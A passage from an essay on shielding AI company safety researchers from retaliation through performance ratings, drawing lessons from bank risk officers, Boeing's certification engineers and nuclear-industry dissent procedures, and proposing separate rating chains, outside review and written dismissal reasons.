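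Embedded evaluators at least don't get their performance ratings from the company they assess. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens. Its *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. Goodfire is less clearly independent, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

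None of these safeguards protects an employee's rating. Thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR may examine safety practices at Anthropic, which could arguably include a pattern of low ratings after employees raise warnings, but neither organisation appears to have announced a review of such ratings.

### Bank risk officers

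A bank's risk officer can refuse a loan that would have earned the bank money. Suppose 40 per cent of the officer's $60,000 bonus is proportional to the lending division's profit. If correctly refusing a loan cuts that profit by a quarter, the officer loses $6,000.

In April 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum, a group of regulators and central banks now called the Financial Stability Board, published principles to remove conflicts of interest in how banks pay risk and control staff. Their pay should be independent of the business areas they oversee and high enough to reflect the importance of the role. EU law later made this separation binding. Control staff's bonuses must depend on the objectives of their own function, and a board committee must oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. A bank can't remove its head of risk without approval from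 the board in its supervisory role.

The best-known evidence comes from the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, who in 2013 published an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large US banks. The index included the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Cautious banks may simply have had both strong risk officers and safer loans, and the index did not test the 2009 pay rule by itself. Still, AI companies have no evidence of this kind.

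The failures mostly involved risk staff who remained too close to the business. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank's independent directors wrote in 2017 that the retail division's risk officer had reported to the head of that division. In an earlier case, Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004 and later told Parliament that he was dismissed for warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied this, and an investigation by its auditor did not support his claim. The EU rule on removing a head of risk would have required the board to consider the reasons before he lost his job, though it would not have settled who was right.

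### Boeing's certification engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't inspect every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work. At Boeing, these engineers check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee later made public, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

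After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in 2020 that forbids the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the work of engineers who check its aircraft programmes. Boeing also changed who managed these engineers to make them more independent of the programmes. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, and communicated the engineers' independence well. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salary and furlough ranking, which determines who is sent on leave first when the company has too little work.

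The panel based this criticism on documents, surveys and interviews, and it had no count of retaliation before and after the change. The panel found that Boeing had moved the engineers' management away from the people the engineers might obstruct, but had not fully protected decisions about the engineers' pay and job security. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving safety researchers their own managers but letting product executives rank them for redundancy.

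### Dissent in nuclear power

US nuclear plants have employee concerns programmes, offices outside the normal chain of command that take safety complaints in confidence. Federal rules forbid operators to retaliate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine those that do.

Staff can still be afraid to raise concerns at a company that has one of these programmes. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, objected that the operator was moving hot fuel into a storage pool too soon after shutting down the reactor. His case and others led the NRC to examine how Millstone treated employees who raised concerns. In October 1996 the commission ordered the operator to hire an independent organisation to oversee its handling of such concerns. The operator also set up a board of senior managers to review proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation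 before it took effect. The first reactor restarted in 1998, after the NRC accepted the improvements.

The Millstone case is fairly good evidence that outside supervision can repair a reporting system, but the operator had an unusually strong reason to cooperate because it could not sell electricity while its reactors were idle. No regulator has comparable power over an AI company's training runs.

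The NRC has a separate procedure for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of people who were not involved in the decision reviews it, and the employee can propose one of the members. A senior official then rules on it in writing, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator had shown that it met earthquake standards. The agency rejected his view the following year but gave him a detailed answer.

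A formal decision like this also ends the argument, which the Environmental Protection Agency's chemicals office had no way to do. The NRC's procedure still does not fully protect a dissenter's career, since the panel rules on the technical question but the employee's manager still writes the appraisal. In a 2018 NRC study, some employees who had raised differing views reported that their appraisals or prospects had suffered as a result.

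### A separate rating chain

An AI company could copy the banks and have Marsh rated by a safety manager who does not report to anyone responsible for launches. The head of safety would answer to a board committee, and safety staff would have their own bonus budget, so they would not compete for money with the colleagues whose work they delay. The same reporting chain would also have to control promotions and selection for redundancy, or the company would have the same gap as Boeing.

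A safety researcher's equity is harder to separate from launch decisions than her performance rating is. If a delayed launch lowers the company's value by 1 per cent, a researcher with $1 million in unvested shares loses $10,000 on paper, whoever rates her. A company could pay its pre-release testers more in cash and less in equity, but they would then gain less if the shares rose, and some would prefer to work elsewhere. Long vesting periods at least give employees with equity a reason to worry about accidents that would reduce the company's value later.

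The strongest objection to a separate chain is that it could cut safety researchers off from the models. People who work on alignment training have to take part in the main training process and need the trust of the engineers who run it. If those engineers see them as inspectors, they may stop inviting them to early discussions, when problems are easiest to fix. Pre-release testers depend less on working closely with the engineers and have more to fear from a launch executive. It would therefore make sense to introduce the separate chain for testers first, and to give alignment trainers a second rater from the safety organisation instead.

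Marsh could still sit with the product team and take daily direction from it while a safety manager rated her. But that manager would have to read her work. Otherwise the rating could depend on what other managers said about her, as Sarah Gallagher's rating did at the Environmental Protection Agency.

A head of safety can also retaliate. If Marsh found a flaw in the safety case that her own department had just signed, she would embarrass the head of safety, who would decide her rating under the separate chain.

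### Outside review when a rating falls

A company could have an outsider check a researcher's rating whenever it falls after the researcher has raised a serious concern, no matter who writes the rating. A written warning that a launch should wait would count as a serious concern, but a routine bug report would not. The reviewer would read the researcher's work, the concern and the manager's notes, and would need the power to change the rating.

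Reviewing only the cases in which a researcher's rating falls after they put a serious concern in writing saves expert time. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers, 40 of whom raise such a concern in a given year. Suppose also that it uses Meta's rating scale, that each researcher has a new but equally good supervisor every year, and that ratings follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.52. About 18 per cent of ratings would then fall from one year to the next solely because supervisors disagree. That makes about seven reviews, or 70 hours of expert time at ten hours each, compared with 2,000 hours for a second reading of everyone's work. Retaliation would add some cases, and keeping the same supervisors would probably remove some.

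Since most of the seven drops would reflect honest ratings, the reviewer should not assume at the outset that the manager retaliated. A check triggered by a drop would also miss a manager who kept Marsh at "Excellent" in a year when she deserved "Outstanding". The company could let her request a review in that situation, though this would mean more cases.

Qualified reviewers are scarce. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar point about Anthropic's evaluators in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Former safety researchers with no stake in the company would be better choices to review ratings than embedded evaluators, if the company can find enough of them. Embedded evaluators know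 the field and have already seen confidential work, but they have little time, and staff might speak to them less freely if they also had power over pay.

Companies also fear that reviewers will take secrets to a rival. In OpenAI's summer trial, the evaluators worked under escort on company devices that never left the building, and a rating review could follow the same rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to closed off even within the organisation. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Reviewing one researcher's year requires access to far fewer secrets than assessing a whole model, and the reviewer would usually not need to see the model's design.

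### Written reasons for dismissal

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they never received a written explanation. Giving dismissed employees a written statement of reasons is the easiest of the three proposals to implement. British law already gives employees with enough service the right to request one.

The statement should give the act, the date and the rule broken. For poor performance, it should identify the work that fell short and the standard that applied. The company could meet most of the confidentiality objection by giving the statement to the employee privately and leaving out technical secrets. Before the company dismisses someone who recently raised a serious concern, a board committee or outside reviewer could read the evidence, much as Millstone's board reviewed disciplinary action.

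Companies may object to such a letter because it would become evidence in court, but an honest employer would also benefit from having recorded its reasons at the time. The more likely problem is that a company will word the letter so cautiously that it contains nothing to dispute. "Breach of trust" would satisfy a rule that required only a written reason, and the employee would still not know which message or document led to her dismissal.
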